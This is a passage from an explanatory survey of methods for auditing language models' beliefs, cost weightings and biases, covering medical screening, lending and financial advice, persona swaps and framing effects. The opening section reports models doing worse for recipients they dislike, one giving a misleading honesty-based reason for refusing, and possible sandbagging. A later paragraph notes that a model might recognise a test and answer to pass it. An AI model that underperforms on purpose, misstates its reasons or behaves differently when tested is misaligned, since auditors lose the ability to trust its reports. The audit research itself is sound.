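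To test whether preferences affected the quality of work, Slama and colleagues had the models answer reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. One of the positive rank correlations was 0.64, although that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, so it can be high even when the effect is tiny.

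Some of the reasons the models gave for refusing these questions were also doubtful. When the money would go to a recipient it disliked, one model was more likely to say that answering would be cheating. An auditor who read only its explanations would have attributed the refusals to a rule about honesty.

There was no detectable effect on longer tasks, in which the models used tools to research questions or solve hacking challenges. But this test used only ten recipients per model and 69 tasks, so it could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on the recipient. Slama and colleagues stress that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results may not hold for a model that deliberates before acting.

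Preferences measured with questionnaires may not carry over to strategic situations either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the weights models give to different outcomes in standard preference tests with the weights that best explain their choices in games. Every model appeared to give substantial weight to the environment in the tests but much less in the games, where the models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff. A company that relied on such a questionnaire before letting a model negotiate for it could overestimate how far the model would consider the other side's interests.

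## Inferring a belief and a set of costs from many choices

A model that decides against treating a patient may assign a 30% chance of illness and give equal weight to a missed case and an unnecessary treatment, or it may assign a 10% chance and give a missed case four times as much weight as an unnecessary treatment. Both accounts predict the same decision, but they call for different remedies. Better medical knowledge could correct a wrong probability, while a hospital that disagrees with the weights has to change the model's priorities.

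### Why one choice fits many beliefs

Let p be the model's probability that the patient is ill. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive, with cost c_FP, and failing to treat a sick one is a false negative, with cost c_FN. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) c_FP, and the expected cost of not treating is p c_FN. Treating is better when p c_FN is the larger of the two, which happens when p exceeds the threshold

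p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so a model that puts the probability at 30% declines. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and a model that puts the probability at 10% also declines.

Watching more decisions does not separate a model's beliefs from its costs. The rule is to treat when the odds of illness, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the cost ratio, c_FN/c_FP, exceed 1. This product is 0.43 in the first account and 0.44 in the second. If one model always assigns half the odds of illness that another does, but its cost ratio is twice as high, the two models will make the same decision for every patient an auditor could show them.

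*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) examined a less extreme version of the problem with simulated agents that form probabilities from the features of each option and usually choose the option with the higher expected utility. The agents' choices showed how reliably they picked the better option, but barely separated their beliefs from their utilities. Choices between lotteries with known probabilities identify the utilities in principle, because the agent's own beliefs don't affect those choices. For the same total number of choices, however, they narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. This figure comes from one experimental design, but it suggests that a few hundred choices may not be enough to separate beliefs from utilities.

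An auditor therefore needs outside information about either the costs or the belief. The auditor can state the costs in the prompt and infer the model's belief from its decisions, or ask the model for its belief separately and infer the costs from its decisions.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder mostly take the first approach. One of their cases is a 70-year-old man with no high blood pressure, no diabetes and a body mass index of 24.4. They put 16 questions about chronic kidney disease to a model, each in a separate conversation. Three ask how likely the disease is: one wants a number, one a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one a choice among five ranges of probability. Another simply asks whether to screen him. The other 12 also ask for a decision, but specify when to say yes, in one of three ways:

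- Screen him if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Failing to screen a patient who has the disease is four times as costly as screening one who does not.
- A bet wins four points if he has the disease and loses one point if he does not.

The formula above gives all three versions a threshold of 20% for anyone who cares only about the average result. Each version also appears with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

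Smolin and Wilder asked nine models these questions about 500 patients from a US health survey. They wrote similar questions for 500 situations in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and the model decides whether to vote a player out. They also wrote questions for 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments, where the model decides which of the two conditions researchers should test again.

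They then assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no question, the chance of a yes follows

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b ln[z / (1 − z)], with b greater than zero.

The number z varies only by patient, while a and b vary only by question. If a is 2.2 and b is 2, for example, the model recommends screening about 10% of the time when z is 0.10, half the time when z is 0.25, and 90% of the time when z is 0.50. The fitted decision threshold is the value of z at which the choice is evenly split, here 0.25. A larger b makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

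A separate equation treats the numerical probability the model reports as a draw from a Beta distribution with mean z. This puts z on the scale of a probability. Without this equation, z could be any score that ranks the patients. The drawback is that any consistent distortion in the reports also distorts z.

Smolin and Wilder also assume that the 16 answers are independent of one another once z is fixed. If something else about the patient affected several answers, such as a very old age that made the model less likely to choose testing, predictions based on z alone would be less accurate.

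To check the predictions, they set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and estimated a, b and the other general quantities from most of the cases. For each test case, they hid either the 13 decisions or the three probability answers, used Bayes' rule to infer z from whichever set was not hidden, and predicted the hidden set.

### How much one number predicts

The main measure is the concordance index. Among pairs of cases that the model answered differently, such as a patient it would screen and one it would not, it is the fraction that the prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general ability. Their chance of answering yes still rose with z, but weakly and noisily, while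 the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z.

One hidden number per case also seemed to be enough. When Smolin and Wilder added a second, or replaced the equation above with more flexible curves, the predictions barely changed for any model or subject.

They then ran a harder test, predicting answers to a type of question left out of the fitting. They fitted a single equation on two of the three ways of stating the terms and predicted answers to the third, or fitted it on two subjects and predicted answers about the third. In this equation, the chance of a yes depends on how far z lies above the stated threshold, in log-odds. Predictions for the best models remained highly accurate even when both the wording and the subject were new, but accuracy dropped considerably for weaker models. Success on this test is better evidence of coherence than success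 on the first, because it requires the model to combine z with the stated costs in roughly the right way.

The comparison may make some of the weaker models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was in the wrong format. Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases this way, so its score covers only the cases where it formatted every answer correctly. The two GPT-5.6 models lost less than 1% of their cases in every subject.

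Few auditors will want to ask 16 questions about every patient, so it matters how much of this accuracy a single stated probability provides. Suppose the other 15 answers predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90, and the stated probability alone predicts it with a concordance of 0.87. Chance is 0.5, so the stated probability provides 0.37 of the 0.40 improvement over chance, or about 93%. For the best models, the actual figure was over 90%, so asking for the probability once is a good way to measure whatever drives their decisions. For weak models, the single answer is a considerably worse measurement, and what it measures also predicts their decisions less well.

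### Does the model apply the costs it is given?

A model can have good concordance without following its instructions. A model that was told to screen at 20% but screened only above 40% would still rank the patients correctly. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were the closest, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's.

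The weaker models also showed framing effects: their thresholds changed between equivalent wordings. They often required a higher probability before accepting a bet, which risk aversion could explain. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have something like degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. The number such a model reports still tends to rise and fall with its decisions, but this does not show that the model calculates that number and then applies the stated rule to it.

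Comparing the fitted threshold with the instructed one can also expose a distortion that comparing reports with decisions would miss. The lending model described earlier always reports half the probability it believes. If the auditor tells it to refuse anyone with at least a 20% risk of default, and it applies this rule to its real belief, it will start refusing applicants at a reported risk of 10%, so the fitted threshold will be half the instructed one. A model that had misunderstood the instruction could produce the same mismatch, so the auditor would know that something was wrong, but not what. A match is weaker evidence against deliberate deception, because a model that recognised the test could apply the rule to its reported figure during the test.

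### When two runs of the same model disagree

All of these results describe the belief as the model's, since each of the 16 answers comes from a separate conversation with its own reasoning. But reasoning is partly random, so two runs can reach different conclusions about the same patient.

These differences in reasoning account for about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a given case. Smolin and Wilder measured this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per subject, and asking for five probabilities after each piece of reasoning.

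This affects how an auditor should collect answers. Suppose the reports on one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the variance comes from the reasoning. If the auditor asks 25 times after a single piece of reasoning, the average answer will typically be about 7 points off the model's overall average, because all 25 answers depend on the same reasoning. Asking once in each of 25 new conversations reduces the typical error to 2 points.

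In a second experiment, they generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers usually predicted other answers after the same reasoning better than they predicted answers after different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. Prediction across different reasoning was still clearly better than chance. The views expressed in different runs therefore overlap a good deal, presumably because the runs use the same weights, but they also vary from run to run.

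So an average is not enough for an audit. Suppose the model's average probability for a patient is 20%, the hospital's threshold is also 20%, and individual runs range from 10% to 30%. About half of the runs will recommend the test, so whether the patient gets it depends on chance. An audit would be more informative if it reported the share of runs that fall on each side of the threshold for each type of patient. If the hospital wants to know why one patient was refused the test, the auditor has to reconstruct the model's belief in that particular run, which requires the run's reasoning text.

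Beckmann and Butlin discuss the view that the mind belongs to a persona that the model sustains across many conversations. Their main objection is that nothing psychological connects those conversations. They also point out that if training left only one persona accessible, this view would again give one mind per model. Until then, an auditor is safer using the deployed system's instructions, since a prompt that casts the model as a cautious nurse might elicit different estimates from one that casts it as an insurer.

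### Inferring costs from decisions

The second approach is to ask the model for its belief and infer the costs from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied it to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, using the heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic cases from the previous section. They again asked for the probability and the decision separately, then searched for the costs that best explained the decisions. Economists call this weighting a revealed preference.

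Deferring has a fixed cost, while diagnosing the illness and ruling it out have the expected costs derived above. Suppose the model puts the chance of illness at 20%, and its costs are 4 for a false positive, 12 for a false negative and 2 for deferring. The expected costs are then 3.2 for diagnosing, 2.4 for ruling out and 2 for deferring. Yamin and colleagues assume that the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to minus its expected cost, which gives 15% for diagnosing, 34% for ruling out and 51% for deferring. A numerical search then finds the costs that make the model's actual decisions most probable.

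Doubling all three costs would keep their ratios the same but change these percentages to 6%, 29% and 65%, so the model would choose the action with the lowest expected cost more often. The size of the fitted costs therefore reflects how consistent the decisions are, and only the ratios describe the model's priorities. In this example, a missed illness counts three times as much as a false alarm.

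Yamin and colleagues also asked each model directly for its cost ratios, once in general and once for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probability, implied the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers added the probability the model had given in the other conversation to the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

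| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

In their self-reports, all four models gave missed illness more weight relative to false alarms than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that self-reported costs do not reliably describe how the models decide.

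The prompts weaken this conclusion somewhat. They tell the model it is helping to design a diagnostic system or assess a patient, and ask what the relative costs "should be". A doctor could sincerely answer that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm, but not meet that standard in practice. The experiment shows that the models don't act on the costs they recommend, which is useful for an auditor to know. It is weaker evidence that they can't describe the costs they do act on, because the prompts didn't ask for those.

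The comparison is also uneven because the fitted costs were scored on the same decisions they were fitted to. With only two ratios to fit, this advantage should be small. A bigger concern is that some models gave nearly the same response to every patient. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the fitted costs matched 99% of decisions and the self-reported ones matched none. If a model almost always defers, a very low fitted cost of deferral is enough to produce such a gap. For Llama, by contrast, the self-reported costs did about as well as the fitted ones overall, and slightly better on colic and fever. This is possible because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of exact matches.

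Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a fairer test. They first trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people, each with random priorities. One, for example, bought flats according to fixed weights on ceiling height and four other features. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then used new choices to infer the weights the models were using, and separately asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. The reported and inferred weights had a correlation of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 or less when models without this training answered the same question. Common sense can't explain the difference, because the priorities were random.

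Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for characters left out of that training. It also improved reports of preferences that the models already had. Self-reports therefore contain some information about how a model decides, but even a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained. An auditor could use self-reports for ideas about what to test, and then fit the weights from the model's choices.

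Because of the identification problem, a consistent distortion in the stated probabilities can bias the fitted costs without being detected. If a model's reported odds are always half of the odds it acts on, the fitted cost of a missed illness will be twice the true one, and the fitted costs will explain the decisions just as well as they would without the distortion. Random error appears to be less of a problem. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%.

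Mistakes in reasoning can also distort the fitted costs. For instance, a model may look selfish when it has only failed to anticipate how others will respond. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates preferences together with several kinds of error, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random choices. This predicted new decisions better than assuming perfect planning, and a description fitted to one game had some predictive value in others.

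### Can a prompt change the costs?

If a model's default costs are unsuitable, a user can tell it which costs to use. Yamin and colleagues tested this by stating the costs in the prompt and fitting them again from the model's new decisions. They measured progress in doublings of the cost ratio. If the ratio starts at 1, the prompt specifies 8 and the new decisions imply 4, the model has made two of the three doublings required. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often fell short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek.

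The fitted costs helped predict how much the prompt would improve a model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much a model's total cost, judged against the true diagnoses, would fall if it adopted the requested ratios and kept its beliefs. The correlation between this prediction and the actual improvement was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the ratios the model had actually adopted. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks because those ratios come from the same decisions whose results they are used to predict.

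More recent models follow such instructions better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) had six models, at three reasoning levels each, decide whether to send patients to an emergency department. They asked the models to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral at ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio when they did not reason. The two Claude models always moved in the right direction but by too little, especially at extreme ratios.

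When no priority was stated, the costs implied by the models' decisions varied widely, both between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that switched to a longer reasoning setting could therefore unintentionally change how its system weighs a missed emergency.

The study grew out of an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that identified only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues asked that model for probabilities, it ranked emergencies above other cases very well. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it identified by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The researchers attribute much of the service's failure to its priorities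 rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

This example shows how useful it can be to separate beliefs from costs, but the evidence is limited. The service caught fewer emergencies than it could have by using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of false alarms, so its priorities can't explain the whole failure. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the service's hidden instructions. The main comparison includes only 64 emergencies, and these appear to be four distinct cases, since each medical scenario came in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. A larger set of 640 emergencies, defined more broadly, showed the same pattern with a smaller improvement of roughly 30%.

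### When beliefs and costs move together

Both approaches assume that an auditor can change or measure one component while the other stays fixed. The May study by Yamin and colleagues contains evidence against this. Adding a probability to the prompt should affect only the model's belief, yet it also changed the implied costs. The models deferred less often, as though the cost of deferring had risen. This happened even when the added probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which should have given it no new information.

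The side effect was large enough to make predictions that ignored it unreliable. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model should gain from receiving the correct probabilities if its costs stayed the same. These predicted gains had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the calculation also allowed the costs to change, the correlation was 0.75. A cost ratio fitted to decisions made without a stated probability may therefore not apply to a product that displays one.

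Stating the costs can also change the belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and then gave them the same evidence with a decision and its payoffs. When the models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. It makes little sense to infer a fixed belief from such a model's decisions, because the belief depends partly on the stakes.

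The researchers reduced both problems by fine-tuning each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. The shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points, and the improvement carried over to subjects that were not in the training. Decisions remained harder when the payoffs had an unfamiliar structure. Because the training never used the true outcomes, it taught the models to be consistent but not accurate. A model trained this way could do much better on the tests in this section and still have inaccurate beliefs.

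The same study tested what models do when the prompt leaves out a cost that the decision depends on. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, they did so in at least 85% of cases, and declined to decide when a cost was missing. This may be more useful to an auditor than a good estimate of the hidden cost, because a model that flags the missing cost doesn't need to assume a value for it.

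### A belief or only a consistent function?

Suppose a simple risk calculator adds points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, converts the total to a probability, and compares that with whatever threshold the user enters. A single number would perfectly predict its answers to Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions, but few people would say that the calculator believes anything about the patient. Good prediction by itself shows only that the answers all depend on the case through one common summary.

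An interpretationist can accept the example and reply that the strongest models do much more than the calculator. They largely treat a bet at four to one and a fourfold cost of error as the same problem, across medicine, games and social science, though nobody programmed them to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar position and contrasts it with the view that a believer needs an internal structure corresponding to the proposition, which predicting behaviour cannot establish. It also notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. All 16 answers might therefore reflect what the model expects a typical doctor to think and still agree with one another.

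For an audit, a more pressing doubt is whether the inferred number represents a belief about kidney disease. If a model based all its answers on how unhealthy the patient seemed in general, one number would still predict them, and Smolin and Wilder would label it a belief about kidneys. Their test with a second hidden number could not reveal this, because every question concerns kidney disease and none separates it from general ill health. Asking the same 16 questions about an unrelated condition would help detect this. If the number inferred from the kidney answers predicted the new answers equally well, even for patients whose real risks of the two conditions differ, it would probably not be a belief about kidney disease.

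The method also can't predict what the model will believe from a new patient's profile alone. It infers z for each patient from some of the model's answers about that patient, and then predicts the model's other answers. Nor can it identify which details in the profile produced the belief. Two lending models could give equally coherent answers even if one responds to an applicant's income and the other to her postcode.

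## Comparing answers to prompts that differ in one detail

An auditor can test whether an applicant's postcode affects a lending model's decision by sending the model the same application twice and changing only the postcode. If the model approves one and refuses the other, the postcode caused the difference, probably because the model makes an unstated link between postcodes and creditworthiness. The auditor doesn't need to know which decision is right or see inside the network.

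The auditor needs to know how much the answers would differ with no change to the prompt. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured both this variation and the effect of changing one detail. They gave seven recent models the finances of 800 real US households and asked what share to hold in stocks, changing only the client's answer to a question about risk. The same person had given both answers, one in 2007 and the other in 2009. The advice moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, but by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers sent an identical prompt twice.

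Such a comparison can reveal an assumption only if changing the detail also changes the assumption. If a model assumes that every client has savings for emergencies, swapping names or postcodes won't reveal this, because the assumption affects both answers equally. To find it, the auditor has to think of emergency savings first.

### How the gap grows as the facts disappear

People who ask a model what to do with their money rarely describe their finances in full, so the model has to fill in the rest. In *Thin Evidence, Thick Priors*, Balasubramanian (2026) tested how much Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, relies on who the client is when it does this. Balasubramanian combined 100 financial profiles with 138 personas and seven levels of disclosure, from eight financial facts to none. This gave 96,600 prompts, each asking what share of the client's money to put in stocks.

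When the prompt included all eight facts, two personas with identical finances got advice that differed by 4.78 percentage points on average. With no facts, the gap was 10.34 points, or 2.16 times as large (95% interval 1.69 to 2.79). Most of that increase was already present when the prompt included only one fact, with a gap 1.69 times as large as with all eight.

A Bayesian adviser would show the same pattern. Suppose its estimate of how much risk a client can afford is a weighted average of what it expects of such people and what the facts indicate, and that each fact has k times the weight of the expectation. If its expectations for two personas differ by D, then after n identical facts its estimates differ by

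D / (1 + nk).

When D = 10 and k = 0.5, the gap is 10 points with no facts, 6.7 with one and 2 with eight. Both clients have the same facts, so adding more can only shrink the gap. An auditor who wants to see a prior should therefore withhold evidence, as Cheng and colleagues did with their random strings.

The measured gaps fit this formula only roughly. The figures for eight facts and none imply a k of about 0.15, which would leave a gap of 9.0 points with one fact, while the reported ratio implies about 8.1. One reason may be that much of the 4.78-point gap does not reflect a prior about identity. Identity explained 5% of the variation in advice within a profile at full disclosure and 96% with no facts. The 96% is close to inevitable, because without facts the 100 profiles become the same prompt and little except the persona can vary. The 5% is more informative, because it suggests that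 most of the gap at full disclosure came from chance, or from reactions to particular pairings of persona and finances that did not recur in other profiles. If gaps are proportional to standard deviations, the part that consistently follows identity grows from about 1 point at full disclosure to about 10 with no facts, a far steeper rise than the headline ratio.

An earlier version of the study reported that several attributes gained influence as facts were removed, but most of those findings lost statistical significance when Balasubramanian clustered the errors by persona. If half of the 138 personas have large households and half have small ones, a comparison between the two groups rests on 138 invented people, however many answers each of them gets. With no facts, the 100 answers for a persona are nearly identical, so treating them as independent makes the standard error about ten times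 too small.

Household size was the only attribute whose influence still grew reliably. Gender had a small effect that remained at full disclosure. Balasubramanian could read gender from the model's activations at every layer, but removing that signal at five layers did not change the overall gap. Either gender contributes little to the gap or the removal missed other copies of the information.

The model's one-line explanations revealed some of its assumptions. When the prompt contained no facts, the model invented incomes, debts and savings, and these were unfavourable more often for larger households. It may have invented them to justify a number it had already chosen. An auditor therefore still needs to test whether they influence the advice, for example by stating the client's real debts and checking whether the advice changes. Some facts displace a prior much better than others. Stating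 only the client's appetite for risk brought the gap into the range seen with two to seven other facts.

The study tested one small model that was more than two years old when the study appeared. That is enough to show that the effect exists and that an audit using only complete files would have missed most of it, but not to establish how large the effect is in a frontier model. The nearest evidence from larger models is mixed. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, a 2026 audit of GPT-4o, found that the model attributed more financial capacity to men than to women with otherwise identical profiles. Adding the client's district sharply reduced the difference, but adding caste did not. More detail apparently helps only if it replaces what the model was inferring from gender.

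By contrast, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found no gender discrimination in portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles. But those profiles varied the investor's risk preferences, and if the prompts stated them, they included the detail that greatly reduced the gap in Llama. The same models might show gender discrimination when given less detail about the client.

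Even a perfect swap of one detail misses some differences in the answers users get. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 recommended different stock allocations to men and women. A third of the difference came from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. The other two-thirds arose because men and women wrote different prompts, which no audit with fixed wording would detect.

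### Writing the suspected assumption into the prompt

An auditor who suspects that a model is making a particular assumption can state that assumption in the prompt. The answer should stay the same if the model was already making it, and change if the model was assuming something else.

Bakshi and colleagues used this approach on the question about risk. When people in the survey answered that question again two years later, 41% chose a different one of its four answers. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.47, and other facts in the profile, such as age and income, predicted 21% of the variation in the answer. A standard formula from test theory then gives (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. So if a client's answer is one step higher, a careful adviser should raise its estimate of her real attitude by only a third of a step.

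The researchers added a line saying that answers to the risk question are very reliable. This hardly changed the advice of five of the seven models, which followed the client's answer 96% to 100% as strongly without the line as with it. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models appear to assume by default that people answer the question almost without error.

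A model that ignored the added line would produce the same result, but the researchers also tested the opposite note, warning the models that about four in ten people later choose a different answer. Four models then cut their response to the answer by more than half, and two others cut it by about a third, so such notes do affect these six. GPT-6.1 Sol cut its response by only 9%, so the first note's lack of effect on it is weak evidence of what it assumes.

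However, the warning changed more than one belief. With it, the models advised clients who had refused any risk to hold 22% of their money in stocks instead of 4%, which overrides what the clients asked for. Asking the client one follow-up question worked better. In a scripted test, it reduced the effect of a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still followed changes that the client confirmed.

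### Swapping the person

Most audits of this kind change a sign of who the person is, but changing nothing else is hard. *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a study from November 2026, tested Jev, the typed-decision model, on complaints that two other models had rewritten in 36 guises. The table shows the average distance between the two sets of probabilities Jev gave the possible remedies when it scored a complaint twice. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set into the other.

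| What differed between the two scorings | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| Order of the options | 0.058 |
| Paraphrase, same persona | 0.091 |
| Paraphrase and persona | 0.092 |

An auditor who looked only at the last row would blame the persona for a distance that paraphrasing alone produces. Different personas added only about 1% to that distance. Nearly half of the variation between versions of the same complaint came from which model had rewritten it. The small effect of personas is reassuring, but Jev is still a concern because a complainant's chance of getting money depended on how someone happened to phrase the complaint.

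The order of the options can matter even more. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited 12 models that return a choice instead of text, collecting 1,638,000 decisions. Wherever order could matter, they ran each item again with two options or sentences swapped. They repeated most runs with other random seeds and batch sizes, and recorded the probability of every option when a model provided them all. Swapping the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices.

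Their reason for recording probabilities is clearest on BBQ, the benchmark whose ambiguous questions have "unknown" as the right answer. A model can choose "unknown" every time and still lean towards the stereotype. If it gives 90% to "unknown", 8% to the stereotyped answer and 2% to the other, it favours the stereotype four to one, and a developer who removed the "unknown" option would see that lean in every decision. Jev chose "unknown" on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues found this kind of hidden lean in its probabilities. Across all the models and categories, 97 of 143 bias scores were statistically significant, and 94 of those followed the stereotype.

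Two of their other results are harder to interpret as bias. For pairs of sentences about social groups, they asked models whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Some answers depended only on the order of the sentences. The probability of picking the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other, so the average of 0.50 looks neutral. One model averaged 0.816, but picking the stereotypical sentence is the correct answer to this question, and a model can recognise a stereotype without believing it.

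They also used 3,000 moral dilemmas that people from the upper and lower ends of the economic scale had judged. Five of eight decision models shifted towards the judgments of the poorer group. But a model that condemned everyone would match 64.1% of the poorer group's judgments and 55.0% of the richer group's, so the models could have shifted this way just by judging more harshly overall.

*Same Question, Different Answers*, a clinical audit from October 2026, compared the advice on quitting smoking that six commercial models from four providers gave to different personas. Every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to older people, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of this difference is medically appropriate, since these drugs are often unsuitable for minors. More surprisingly, five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices, in some cases by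 more than one category out of seven. This may reflect an implicit assumption that experts already know the basics. An auditor could test this by adding a line in which the expert says they know nothing about the subject.

### A catalogue of everyday decisions

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of bias in everyday life rather than in hiring, lending and medicine, the usual subjects of audits. The researchers took activities from a US survey of how people spend their time, and GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario for each with two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 personas from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and the researchers compared how often the groups chose each action. They ended up with 506 scenarios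 in which the groups differed.

The search was designed to find differences, so the 506 cases don't show how common bias is, as Alexander and colleagues acknowledge. They allowed the software up to four attempts at each of 804 combinations of activity and group type, and kept scenarios with a p-value below 0.05. If the groups never really differed, up to 19% of the combinations, or about 150, could still have yielded a case by chance. Chance could therefore explain many of the 506 cases, though not most of them.

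Patterns that recur across unrelated scenarios are better evidence than single cases. In 20 cases about formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. The difference went in the same direction in 15 of the 20 cases.

It is less clear where the assumption enters, because the model invented a name, background, personality and preferences for each persona before the scenario began. A persona may text a childcare provider instead of using the website because the model wrote her as informal, in which case the group label influenced her choice only through her biography. Changing the label while keeping the biography fixed would test whether the label also affects the choice directly. The model was also acting as these people, and a model that predicts how a group behaves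 may not apply those predictions when it advises a member of that group.

The researchers then asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review. Participants prioritized scenarios with high stakes or broad relevance, and gave less weight to the size of the difference. Some excused stereotypes that seemed true to life. When female personas were more likely to set off an outdoor siren at the sight of a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Such a panel can raise concerns that experts would miss in an audit, but it may overlook stereotypes its members also hold.

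### Turning a proposal into its opposite

The detail that changes can also be the wording of the question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. Some prompts proposed that the people involved should take the action in question, and others proposed that they should not. A model that agrees with the first proposal ought to disagree with the second.

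To compare the two wordings, the researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. By this measure, the four smallest models supported the action 24% of the time with one wording and 77% with the other. These figures are easier to interpret when converted back into the models' original answers.

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Counted as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 76% | 24% |
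| They should not do it | 23% | 77% | 77% |

These models disagreed with about three-quarters of proposals under either wording. Their moral views seemed to reverse mostly because the models tend to answer no, much as Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation. An auditor who had asked only one version, whichever it was, would have reported a firm moral position.

Rejecting both proposals is consistent if one holds that the action is permissible but not required. Human readers checked a sample of 198 responses and found only one that gave this reason. They also found that the simple count overstated support for the actions by 38%, and that in 13% of responses the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. A language model could not replace the human readers because it classified abstentions and hedges as verdicts.

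Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement among models still fell from 73% to 59% when the proposal became negative. Lowering the temperature to zero did not help, so randomness is not the cause. Reasoning helped. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive than the version without it. Financial and business dilemmas produced almost twice the sensitivity of medical ones, but with only two dilemmas per field, the difference may come from the particular stories.

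### Changing the definition of a word

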